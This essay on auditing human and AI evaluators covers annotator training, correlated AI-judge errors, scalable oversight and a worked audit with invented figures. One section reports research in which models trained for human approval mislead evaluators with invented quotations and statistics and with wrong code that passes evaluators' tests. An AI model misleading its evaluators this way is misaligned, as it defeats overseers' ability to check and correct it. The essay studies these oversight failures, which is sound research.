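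Known cases are useful for measurement even if they don't improve performance. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting them did not raise sensitivity above that of double screening.

### Which annotators, and how they trained

Professional status is a poor measure of skill. In *Rubrik's Cube*, Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited three professional English examiners and four contractors without that background, whom they had interviewed for attention to detail and language ability. Everyone studied worked examples, completed a timed practice session and got their marked answers back to learn from. They then answered 110 reading-comprehension questions and graded 110 essays by learners of English as beginner, intermediate or advanced.

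The professionals were very slightly better at grading essays, and the contractors at reading comprehension. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues concluded that careful selection and enough training can match professional expertise. The study had only seven people, too few to detect a moderate difference between the groups. It also didn't test the contractors before training, so nobody can tell how much of their performance came from selection and how much from practice.

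The essay task may have given the professionals little chance to use their expertise. People chose the right grade only about 55% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing, and both groups gave the top grade about half as often as they should have. The researchers had deliberately withheld the scoring rubric from both groups, and part of an examiner's skill is applying a known standard. An auditor would give both groups the rubric and test them again before concluding that the professionals lacked skill.

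An apparent difference between types of case can actually be a difference between evaluators. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026), students read sentences from TED talks on 11 subjects and labeled each as evaluative or not, depending on whether the speaker expressed a feeling or judgment. Pairs of students agreed moderately well on entertainment, politics, education and technology, but much less on history and psychology.

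The low scores for history and psychology could mean that these subjects are harder to label, or they could come from the students who labelled them, because each student worked on talks from only one subject, with two students per talk. After looking more closely, Imamovic and colleagues concluded that the scores depended on which students had done the labelling. They mention differences in English and fatigue, as well as unfamiliar topics and specialised terms.

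The same problem can affect an analysis that splits a fall in accuracy by type of case. If one tired reviewer handled all the database patches, database patches will appear hard. Giving each reviewer a random selection of every type avoids this and lets the auditor compare types within each reviewer's verdicts. It needs no more labels than giving each reviewer a single type.

As with AI judges, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. The students who labelled the entertainment talks agreed with each other more than most, but agreement on those talks was among the lowest once a senior researcher's labels were included.

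### Judging a model trained for approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to win people's approval, affects the evaluators who judge the model.

They used two tasks. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words) and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult coding problem. For the questions, they trained one model with a reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward based on general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to build a reward the same way, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study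 had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests.

The evaluators included 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, such as teachers, writers and students. The other 10 were students who were experienced Python programmers. Evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and the programmers could run the code on their own tests. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which version of the model had produced an output. For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and compared the evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF. They measured false acceptance only on questions that both versions got wrong.

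| | Questions, reward from similar arguments | Questions, reward from general preferences | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| False acceptance after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All errors before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All errors after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |

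The models hardly became more accurate, so these figures also show which outputs won the extra approvals. A newly approved wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while a newly approved correct output raises approval and lowers error. If accuracy stays the same,

extra wrong outputs approved = (rise in approval + rise in errors) / 2,

extra correct outputs approved = (rise in approval − rise in errors) / 2.

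For programming, evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs per 100 outputs than before, and almost exactly as many correct ones. For the questions, they approved about 8 to 11 more wrong answers per 100, while approvals of correct answers rose by one in one experiment and fell by about five in the other. The evaluators had become worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient, as people tend to become when bad cases are rare.

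Wen and colleagues also ruled out simpler explanations. Error rates rose for 71–90% of the individual evaluators, so a few gullible people didn't produce the result. Nor did less effort, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Harder questions can't explain the rise in false acceptance, because both versions had failed the same questions.

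In another experiment, they rewarded models for being correct rather than for winning approval, and false acceptance rose much less. This suggests that the reward matters, and that a model's newness alone doesn't mislead people. But a model trained for approval may learn to make errors that are unfamiliar to evaluators, errors that they lack the skill to catch, or both.

### Why the result fits both causes

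Some evidence suggests unfamiliarity. The programmers often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, for example by reading past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, so this habit became less useful. Its wrong programs also tended to pass the evaluators' own tests. One passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test suite, while the original model's program failed the evaluator's first test despite passing 58.3% of the suite. A programmer who had seen a few of these cases might learn to try larger and stranger inputs.

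On the questions, the trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. Evaluators who knew this could check whether a quotation appeared in the passage. When the reward was based on similar arguments, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time. People who merely can't tell which answer is right should be wrong no more than 50% of the time, as if they had tossed a coin, so the arguments must have pushed them towards wrong answers. Practice with feedback could at least teach them to trust the arguments less.

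Other evidence points to a capability gap. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, which makes them harder to follow even for someone used to the style. Few people can read 3,700 words carefully in three minutes. Other people had established the correct answers to these questions without a time limit, so people can do the task, though possibly not in three minutes.

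The evaluators' training doesn't show whether their errors came from lack of skill or from unfamiliarity. Each evaluator judged ten outputs in a training phase, which taught them the interface and let Wen and colleagues drop those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. Ten outputs are too few to show what longer practice would do. The researchers also note that they did not study evaluators of differing ability.

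### The condition that would settle it

In the missing condition, evaluators would practise with feedback on the trained model's outputs, then be tested on fresh problems with the same time limit. A second group would practise for the same length of time on the original model's outputs, and a third would not practise. The figures below, for wrong programs that evaluators passed, are invented.

| Practice with feedback | Original model's wrong programs | Trained model's wrong programs |
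|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 48% |
| On the original model's programs | 22% | 42% |
| On the trained model's programs | 25% | 30% |

Without practice, false acceptance is 18 points higher for the trained model. When evaluators have practised on the model they are judging, the difference is 30 − 22 = 8 points. About 10 of the 18 points therefore came from unfamiliarity, and the other 8 from errors that are harder to catch. If practice on the trained model's programs had reduced false acceptance only from 48% to 40%, the difference would still be 18 points, and unfamiliarity would explain none of the rise.

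A further test without a time limit would show how much of the remaining error came from haste. Adding a group of expert competitive programmers would show whether more skill helps, if they got the same practice. Without it, they might fail because the trained model's habits are new to them too.

The model has to stay fixed during the experiment. If developers kept training it on the practised evaluators' verdicts, it could learn new ways to win their approval, and the auditor would be measuring a different model by the end. The experiment also needs more than the ten programmers in the original study, because dividing them into three groups would leave only three or four in each.

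## Choosing a remedy that fits the cause

In the example at the start, practice on 300 long patches cut the code reviewer's false acceptance rate from 50% to 30%. Practice on another 300 would probably lower it little further, and the remaining false acceptances need a different remedy. In the table below, "measured" means an experiment tested the remedy, "indirect" means a related result supports the entry, and "argued" means the entry rests on reasoning alone.

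| Remedy | Capability gap | Distribution mismatch | Contested cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI judge or better-qualified people | Helps (measured) | Unreliable (indirect) | No help (argued) |
| Verified reference answer | Helps (measured) | May help (indirect) | Hides the dispute (argued) |
| More time, reasoning or tools | Helps (measured) | May help (indirect) | No help (argued) |
| Splitting the task into parts | May help (argued) | No help (argued) | Can isolate the disputed part (argued) |
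| AI critiques | Mixed results (measured) | May help (indirect) | No help (argued) |
| Training or practice on deployment cases | No help, by definition | Helps (measured for AI judges, indirect for people) | Teaches one side's view (argued) |
| Recalibration | No help (argued) | Helps if only the evaluator's standard is off (argued) | No help (argued) |
| Detecting unfamiliar cases and referring them | Misses hard cases of a familiar kind (argued) | Helps if the next evaluator does better on them (indirect) | No help (argued) |
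| More AI judges | Little help if they share errors (measured) | Little help if they share errors (measured) | Yields a majority but settles nothing (argued) |
| Clearer instructions | No help (argued) | May help (indirect) | Helps if ambiguity caused the dispute (argued) |
| A decision about what the organisation wants | No help | No help | Settles the case, by definition |

### Stronger evaluators, reference answers and tools

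Before replacing an evaluator, it makes sense to find out what the evaluator lacks. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer, but they caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge, for example of a particular Python library, and only then to the difficulty of the bugs. A checklist might make the reviews more thorough, and a reviewer who knows the library could supply the missing knowledge, but a more senior generalist might do neither.

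The best recent evidence, including the tests of GPT-4o and o3-mini described earlier, supports reference answers and extra reasoning, but the two remedies suit different work. An expert can write one reference answer to a financial question and use it to check every model's response. In ordinary software development, each issue usually gets one patch, so writing a reference fix takes about as much effort as doing the work. Letting the judge run the code and using experts only for a sample of cases takes less effort.

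### Splitting a task into parts

A reviewer who can't follow 400 lines across six modules may be able to check one module at a time. Bowkis and colleagues give debate between two AI systems as another example of splitting a task, because a person may need to judge only the one step the argument depends on. They point out that some parts will still require judgement and that experts may disagree about them. Splitting a task is useful only if people judge the parts more accurately than the whole.

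Small errors on the parts also add up. Suppose a reviewer checks ten parts of a patch and rejects the patch if any part looks wrong. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 3% of sound parts, and these errors are independent, only about 74% of good patches (0.97¹⁰) will pass. A bug caused by how two sound modules interact may not appear in any single part. An auditor should therefore measure how often the reviewer accepts good and bad whole patches, even if the reviewer does well on the parts.

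### AI critiques

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code. Contractors added subtle bugs to ChatGPT's answers and described each bug. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write the kind they rated highly.

On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote more comprehensive critiques than those who worked alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a human rater had called flawless. Contractors who reviewed these answers with its critiques agreed 24% of the time that the reported problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low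 ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference arises because CriticGPT selected the answers that contractors reviewed with critiques, though a critic is also meant to find the answers that need a second look.

Critiques helped much less with difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. A critique of each program raised their accuracy slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant. The researchers had needed many attempts from ChatGPT to get correct solutions to these problems, while the critic wrote only one critique per program. They suspect this imbalance explains the result, because the critic couldn't spot the bugs either.

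The two results are consistent if critiques mostly make reviewers more thorough. In ordinary code, the contractors' main weakness was making too few comments, which a list of possible problems fixes. In the competition problems, they needed skill that the critic also lacked. The experiment used an early critic, and models have become much better at judging code since 2024, so a current critic would probably help more with the same problems. Even so, an auditor should check whether the critic can find known bugs on its own before expecting it to make up for a reviewer's lack of skill. The auditor should also measure the true acceptance rate, because a critic that reports nonexistent bugs can lead a reviewer to reject good work.

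### When the evaluator defers to the model

People with an AI assistant can score well without evaluating the assistant. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 399 attempts at specialised exam questions from that study. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none.

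If cross-examining the model had produced the gains, longer conversations should have helped. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants instead answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The evidence for this is indirect, since harder questions probably also led to longer conversations. But this strategy alone can produce the reported pattern, as an invented example shows. A person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and accepts the model's answers to the others. The stronger model correctly answers every question the person knows.

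| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70% correct | 90% correct |
| Person with the model | 82% correct | 90% correct |
| Share of the model's errors that the person accepts | 60% | 100% |

The person alone would score 55%, guessing among four options on the questions they can't answer. With the weaker model, the pair scores higher than either the person or the model alone. With the stronger model, the score is higher, but the person contributes nothing and catches no errors.

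Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the preliminary one, 192 people discussed difficult two-choice questions with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and the people who used it were right 69% of the time. Others, who also saw the model's arguments for both options, were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's accuracy.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually but not always correct, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got a list of guiding questions written by GPT-4. The guided group scored 73% and the other group 74%, while accepting all of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%.

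The research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer, but few had any background in these subjects, so they may not have known what a contradiction would look like. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Participants were therefore relying on help from a model that lacked the same knowledge they did.

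These null results apply to simple kinds of help, not to longer debates or stronger assistants. However, they agree with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Anyone testing an assisted evaluator should therefore compare it with accepting every verdict from the assistant, and separately report its accuracy on cases the assistant gets wrong. It also makes sense to record the evaluator's own verdict before revealing the assistant's.

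### What an old error rate guarantees

Remedies for distribution mismatch start with cases from deployment, because even a very low error rate on other cases guarantees little. Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute has examined this problem for debates in which two AI systems argue and a person answers small questions that decide the outcome. He considers the assumption that the person wrongly answers at most a fraction ε of questions from a known distribution, though nobody knows which answers are wrong.

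Let *p*(*x*) be the share of question *x* in that distribution and *q*(*x*) its share among the questions that the person actually gets. Let *e*(*x*) be 1 if the person answers *x* wrongly and 0 otherwise. If *W* is the largest value of *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), then

Σ *q*(*x*)*e*(*x*) = Σ [*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*)] *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) ≤ *W* Σ *p*(*x*)*e*(*x*) ≤ *W*ε.

So the new limit on the error rate is ε times the largest density ratio. Suppose a person errs on 1% of ordinary questions, and one odd type makes up 0.5% of those questions. If debaters learn to steer the argument so that this type makes up 20% of the questions, the ratio is 40 and the limit rises to 40%. The person's actual error rate could reach 20.4%, if they fail on every odd question and a few others. If the odd type never occurs among ordinary questions, the ratio is infinite and the assumption no longer limits the error rate.

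The same calculation applies to the reviewer who moved from a mix of 80% routine and 20% difficult patches to equal shares of each. The largest ratio of new share to old is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so a validation error rate of 10% guarantees an error rate of at most 25% on the new mix. With the reviewer's error rates of 5% and 30% on the two types, the true figure would be 17.5%. The guarantee also requires the reviewer to give the same verdict on the same patch as before, which tiredness or a shorter time limit could prevent.

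Irving proposes letting one debater overrule the person's answers on up to a fraction ε of questions, so that a claim wins only if it survives that many errors anywhere. This may be too strict, because if only a few questions bear on a true claim, the debater can overrule all of them and defeat it. ε is also difficult to estimate, but a larger team with more expertise and time could estimate it by rechecking a sample of the person's answers, provided the sample comes from questions asked in real debates.

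### Fresh labels, training and practice

Fresh labels from deployment cases can be used to train an AI judge or to give people practice. Training a judge of mathematics answers from scratch on the new models' answers usually worked better than updating an existing judge. Nobody has yet run the experiment described earlier, in which human evaluators practise on the outputs of a model trained for approval. A company could run a small version of it with each new model.

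Bad outputs may be too rare to fill a practice set, so an auditor may want to plant bugs. OpenAI's contractors planted bugs that were more severe and harder to catch than those people had found in ordinary use. Before OpenAI added a search for longer critiques, CriticGPT had learned from these planted bugs to leave out many types of error that were uncommon among them. Reviewers who practise only on planted bugs could pick up the same habit, so the practice set should include as many of the new model's own mistakes as the auditor can find.

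### Recalibration

Recalibration helps when an evaluator can still tell better outputs from worse ones but has the wrong standard. Suppose a judge scores patches from 0 to 10 and passes those with at least 6, but gives every patch from a new model two points too many. Raising the threshold to 8 restores the old acceptance rates. But if the judge gives good and bad patches similar scores, no threshold will separate them.

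Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found what may be an error of standard. They compared three language models with Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and writes no text. On essays by learners of English, 36% of human ratings were in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4% for each language model and for Jev, whichever of two ways the researchers asked Jev the question. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. Adding a constant to the judges' ratings might remove much of this error, but estimating the constant would require labelled essays.

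Recalibration can also correct a judge's stated confidence. LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model on summaries and found that the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 14.5 points on English text and 20.0 points when only the summaries were in another language. They then replaced, deleted or inserted words at random. Accuracy fell faster than confidence when they altered a few words, but confidence fell too when they altered many, and the gap closed. Confidence was therefore least reliable on summaries that were only somewhat unfamiliar. Recalibration would not have improved the model's choices, because the model would still have ranked the same summary first.

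### Detecting unfamiliar cases and passing them on

If an auditor can recognise unfamiliar cases, the evaluator can refer them to someone else and judge the rest. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector that classes a pair of summaries as unfamiliar if the reward model gives both low scores. It rated a randomly chosen pair of translated summaries as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen English pair 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When only the prompt was in another language, the figure was 63%.

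This is too weak for most uses. If the detector's scores followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that referred 20% of the familiar cases would catch only about half of the unfamiliar summaries. A pair of bad summaries in plain English could also get low scores and look unfamiliar. Unfamiliar cases are also not always misjudged. Translating the prompts lowered this reward model's accuracy by only two points, so most referrals made because of translation would have been unnecessary.

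An alternative is to refer the cases on which the evaluator is least confident. Rao and Callison-Burch did this with Jev on nine sets of human-labelled data, passing its uncertain verdicts to a language model. On the referred cases, the combination simply uses this second judge's verdict. It can therefore beat the second judge working alone only on the cases that Jev keeps:

gain over the second judge = share kept × (Jev's accuracy on kept cases − the second judge's accuracy on them).

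In one test on ratings of chatbot replies, Jev kept 301 of 352 cases and referred the other 51 to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of those 51, only Gemini was right on 16 and only Jev on one, so Jev had referred the right cases. But Jev was right on 54.5% of the cases it kept, and Gemini would have been right on 56.1% of them. Overall, the combination scored 52.8%, below the 54.3% Gemini scored when it judged all 352 cases.

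Across the nine datasets, the best combination with a fast, cheap language model beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. But on seven datasets, referral kept a combination within two points of the best language model's accuracy for less than half that model's cost.

To improve accuracy, the evaluator has to refer cases to a source that is right where the evaluator is wrong, such as an expert, a test that runs the code, or a search for evidence. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this for factual claims. When a panel of AI judges accepts a claim and the risk of a shared error is high, the method checks the claim against evidence instead of asking another judge.

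### Adding judges that share errors

Adding judges to a panel is a popular remedy that works well if the judges err independently. Nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would reach a correct majority verdict on a yes-or-no question about 90% of the time. But AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. On HealthBench, the set of health conversations described earlier, Rao and Callison-Burch collected 92 of Jev's errors. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 55.8% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

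Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such overlap costs. If the errors of *k* judges have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

Nine judges from seven model families had to decide, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and the reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between judges, φ, was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / 4.13 = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

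| Dataset | Votes the nine judges were worth | Majority of the nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

If the nine judges on the MNLI panel had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time, and all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one of the 1,000 items. They were all wrong on 51. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Giving the more accurate judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

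Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be contested cases. Disagreement doesn't explain Jev's most confident errors on HealthBench. Physicians were unanimous on 11 of the 12 that Rao and Callison-Burch examined, yet the language models repeated 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 if their errors had been independent.

Using different models, prompts or training runs doesn't solve the problem either, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), in which ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. The paper also shows that repeated votes can make a difference between two models look more certain than it is. In samples of 100 comparisons, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

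More expensive judges can make the same errors as cheaper ones. Rao and Callison-Burch examined Jev's 84 most confident errors on seven datasets with graded ratings. Cheap language models repeated 96% of them, and higher-priced models from the same companies repeated 95%. If the errors were independent, the models would have repeated about half. Google's more expensive model cost roughly three times as much to run as its cheaper one. If unstated conventions caused these errors, a page of labelled examples might have helped more than the more expensive model.

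A panel is still useful to someone who has no labels and can't tell which judge is best, because it usually beats the average judge. With a few hundred labels, an auditor can find the best judge and spend the rest of the money on evidence the judges don't share.

### More examples when knowledge is missing

Labelled examples can't teach everything either. A reviewer who doesn't know how a library handles simultaneous requests may see 50 patches that misuse it, each marked "bad", and still not understand what is wrong with them. The examples might help with a patch that looks similar, but not with a new misuse. The library's documentation or an hour with someone who knows it would probably help more.

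Practice without that knowledge can even appear to work. For example, the reviewer may learn from the labels only that the new model's patches are often bad, and become stricter.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| True acceptance rate | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Youden index | 0.40 | 0.40 |

After practice, the reviewer is no better at telling good patches from bad ones and rejects 30% of the good ones. An auditor who looked only at false acceptance would miss this and report that practice had removed 20 points of distribution mismatch. Auditors should therefore report the change in true acceptance alongside any estimate of what practice removed.

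### Work that nobody can check reliably

Every remedy so far assumes that someone can eventually establish the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assumption fails for parts of AI safety research. They consider a plan in which AI agents research how to make the next model safe, and people use the results to decide whether to release it. Some of that work has no clear criteria, and people make systematic errors when they judge it. One example is deciding how much a test of honesty in one setting reveals about honesty in another. Another is weighing ten papers that all depend on the same doubtful assumption and so may together provide little more evidence than one.

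Training the agents on people's approval would teach them to satisfy the flawed judgement. In most fields, later experiments expose such errors, but here the error could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone noticed. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the only remaining approaches are generalisation and scalable oversight.

With generalisation, developers train agents on research tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But nobody can confirm that it does without being able to judge the new tests. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about ordinary changes between training and use, because an agent can keep learning from deployment cases. Continued learning also needs correct labels for those cases, so it can't make up for people's inability to judge them.

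Scalable oversight would help people judge the hard task itself, usually by splitting it into easier ones. Existing methods combine the parts as steps in a logical argument, but a safety assessment has to combine probabilities that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues know of no method that does this satisfactorily.

One reader of Bowkis and colleagues' online summary replied that people will trust AI research less. On this view, a million AI-written papers might change minds only as much as a few thousand human-written ones, so the main harm would be lost productivity, not false confidence. This seems right if people know roughly how unreliable the work is. But on tasks where they can't recognise errors, they have no good way to learn how much less to trust it.

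Another reader, who works on verifying physical systems, thought that part of the problem is easier to check than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations in which a system must behave well and measure how many the tests have covered. The reader conceded that such a list may be incomplete and doesn't help with combining related evidence.

Anthropic makes a similar point in a 2026 report on automated research, noting that public benchmarks already exist for failures such as deception. An agent working on these failures gets its score from a benchmark instead of a fallible person, so its progress is measurable. But someone still has to judge whether the benchmark reflects the model's behaviour in real use, which is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

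Joe Carlsmith suggested a different order of work in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). Developers would first automate experimental research, which is easier to evaluate, and use it to test and improve the methods for evaluating the rest. This depends on finding those methods before anyone has to rely on the harder research.

Bowkis and colleagues propose testing candidate methods now on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. Non-experts would use the method, and their verdicts could be scored against the experts'. They also suggest using finished research projects whose results are too recent for the AI agents to have seen in training. Both kinds of task have reference labels, so an auditor could measure how much of the non-experts' capability gap a method removes.

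## A complete audit worked through with numbers

The following audit and its costs are invented. A company's chatbot answers patients' medical questions, and an AI judge passes or rejects a sample of 10,000 answers a year. The judge was trained on 2,000 labelled answers from an older chatbot and was 90% accurate on the validation cases. The company has since switched to a new chatbot and wants to know whether the judge still works, and what to do if it doesn't.

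The auditor draws 1,300 of the new chatbot's answers at random, ignoring the judge's verdicts because selecting answers by verdict would distort the error rates. A panel of physicians labels the answers and marks 100 as contested. The auditor sets those aside and randomly divides the other 1,200 into four groups of 300.

### Four conditions

The original judge marks the first group with no help. For the second, a new copy of the judge gets practice by training on 2,000 labelled answers from the new chatbot instead of the old one. For the third, the original judge sees a reference answer to each question. A second physician has checked these reference answers, because a faulty one could mislead the judge. For the fourth, the practised copy also sees the reference answers. No question appears in both training and testing.

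This is a factorial design, which medical researchers use to test two treatments at once. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* (Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trial in which patients received aspirin, a fatty acid, both or neither. In the audit, each group happens to contain 200 good answers and 100 bad ones.

| Condition | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Accuracy |
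|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 180 of 200 | 52 of 100 | 76% |
| Practice | 180 of 200 | 31 of 100 | 83% |
| Reference answers | 182 of 200 | 24 of 100 | 86% |
| Both | 186 of 200 | 13 of 100 | 91% |

The judge's accuracy without help has fallen by 14 points since validation, and it now accepts 52% of bad answers. Practice lowers that to 31%, while the judge still accepts 90% of good answers, so practice hasn't simply made it stricter.

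### How the order changes the credit

Together, the two remedies add 15 points, but the credit for each depends on which comes first.

| Order | Credit for practice | Credit for reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice first | 83 − 76 = 7 | 91 − 83 = 8 |
| Reference answers first | 91 − 86 = 5 | 86 − 76 = 10 |
| Average | 6 | 9 |

Applied separately, the remedies add 7 and 10 points. Together they add 15, two fewer than the sum, because they correct some of the same errors. Either remedy may correct mistakes in units, for example, so that gain is counted under whichever is applied first.

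Banks have the same problem when they explain why a forecast of loan losses has changed, according to Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. Analysts often update one input at a time and record how much the forecast moves. The steps always add up to the total change, but a different sequence gives each input a different share. Averaging over all possible sequences removes this dependence and keeps the total. The result is the Shapley value, which for practice is

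½ × [(83 − 76) + (91 − 86)] = 6 points.

Splitting the overlap equally gives the same answer, since 7 − 1 = 6 and 10 − 1 = 9. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (Jansma, 2026) shows that the two calculations agree for any number of factors. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of average in *Why did the Model Fail?* to divide a model's loss of accuracy among several changes in its data. They had to estimate most combinations of changes by reweighting old cases, whereas the auditor can run every combination of remedies directly.

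The number of combinations doubles with each added remedy, so three remedies need eight conditions and ten need 1,024. Mei and Lin also point out that every combination has to make sense. For instance, an auditor couldn't treat "training the judge to use reference answers" as a separate remedy, because it makes no sense without the reference answers.

The averages divide credit fairly, but they aren't the right figures for the diagnosis. The judge normally works without reference answers, so the distribution mismatch is 7 points and the capability gap is the 17 points of error that remain after 2,000 practice cases. Adding reference answers then removes 8 of those 17. Kahan and colleagues make a similar point about medical trials, where an effect averaged over patients who do and don't take another drug seldom reflects how doctors use the treatment.

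### How uncertain the estimates are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard errors for comparisons of this kind. If two separate groups of *n* cases have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% margin of error for the difference is

1.96 × √{[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*}.

For practice alone, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √[(0.1824 + 0.1411) / 300], or about 6.4 points, so the true gain could plausibly be from less than one point to about 13.

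The overlap is less certain because its calculation uses all four accuracies, each with its own sampling error:

1.96 × √[(0.1824 + 0.1411 + 0.1204 + 0.0819) / 300] ≈ 8.2 points.

The data are therefore compatible with an overlap of ten points, but also with remedies that reinforce each other and together add six points more than the sum of their separate effects.

Reducing the margin to two points would take about 5,050 cases per condition, or 20,200 in all. Even then, a true overlap of two points would have only a 50% chance of reaching statistical significance. For an 80% chance, the auditor would need about 10,300 cases per condition.

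The averaged effects are much easier to estimate than the overlap. All 1,200 cases contribute to each, and the margin is 4.1 points, half that of the overlap. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, shows that detecting an interaction half as large as an average effect takes 16 times as many cases as detecting the average effect. The overlap is an interaction, and here it is only a third as large as the average effect of practice, so detecting it takes 36 times as many.

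Reporting all four accuracies, along with the overlap and its margin, is better than testing whether the overlap is significant and assuming there is none if it isn't. Kahan and colleagues warn that most factorial trials can detect only very large interactions, and that choosing the analysis according to this test can bias the results.

### Marking the same cases in every condition

The auditor could get narrower margins by having the judge mark the same 300 cases in all four conditions. This would also save money, because the physicians would label 300 uncontested cases instead of 1,200 and write 300 reference answers instead of 600. Suppose the totals come out the same as before. The auditor can now see how the judge marked each case in each condition.

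| Cases | No help | Practice | Reference answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 | right | right | right | right |
| 12 | wrong | right | wrong | right |
| 21 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 15 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| 6 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| 6 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| 15 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Practice alone corrects 27 verdicts and spoils 6, a net gain of 21 cases or 7 points. The other 267 verdicts don't change, so differences in difficulty between those cases no longer add noise to the comparison. The margin is now

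1.96 × √[(share of verdicts that changed − difference²) / *n*] = 1.96 × √[(0.11 − 0.07²) / 300] ≈ 3.7 points.

Either remedy alone would have corrected 15 of the errors, while 9 others needed both. These two effects work in opposite directions, so the overlap is the difference between them, which is 6 cases, or two points.

| Effect | Estimate | Margin, separate cases | Margin, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
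| Practice alone | 7 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Reference answers alone | 10 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Practice added to reference answers | 5 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Reference answers added to practice | 8 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
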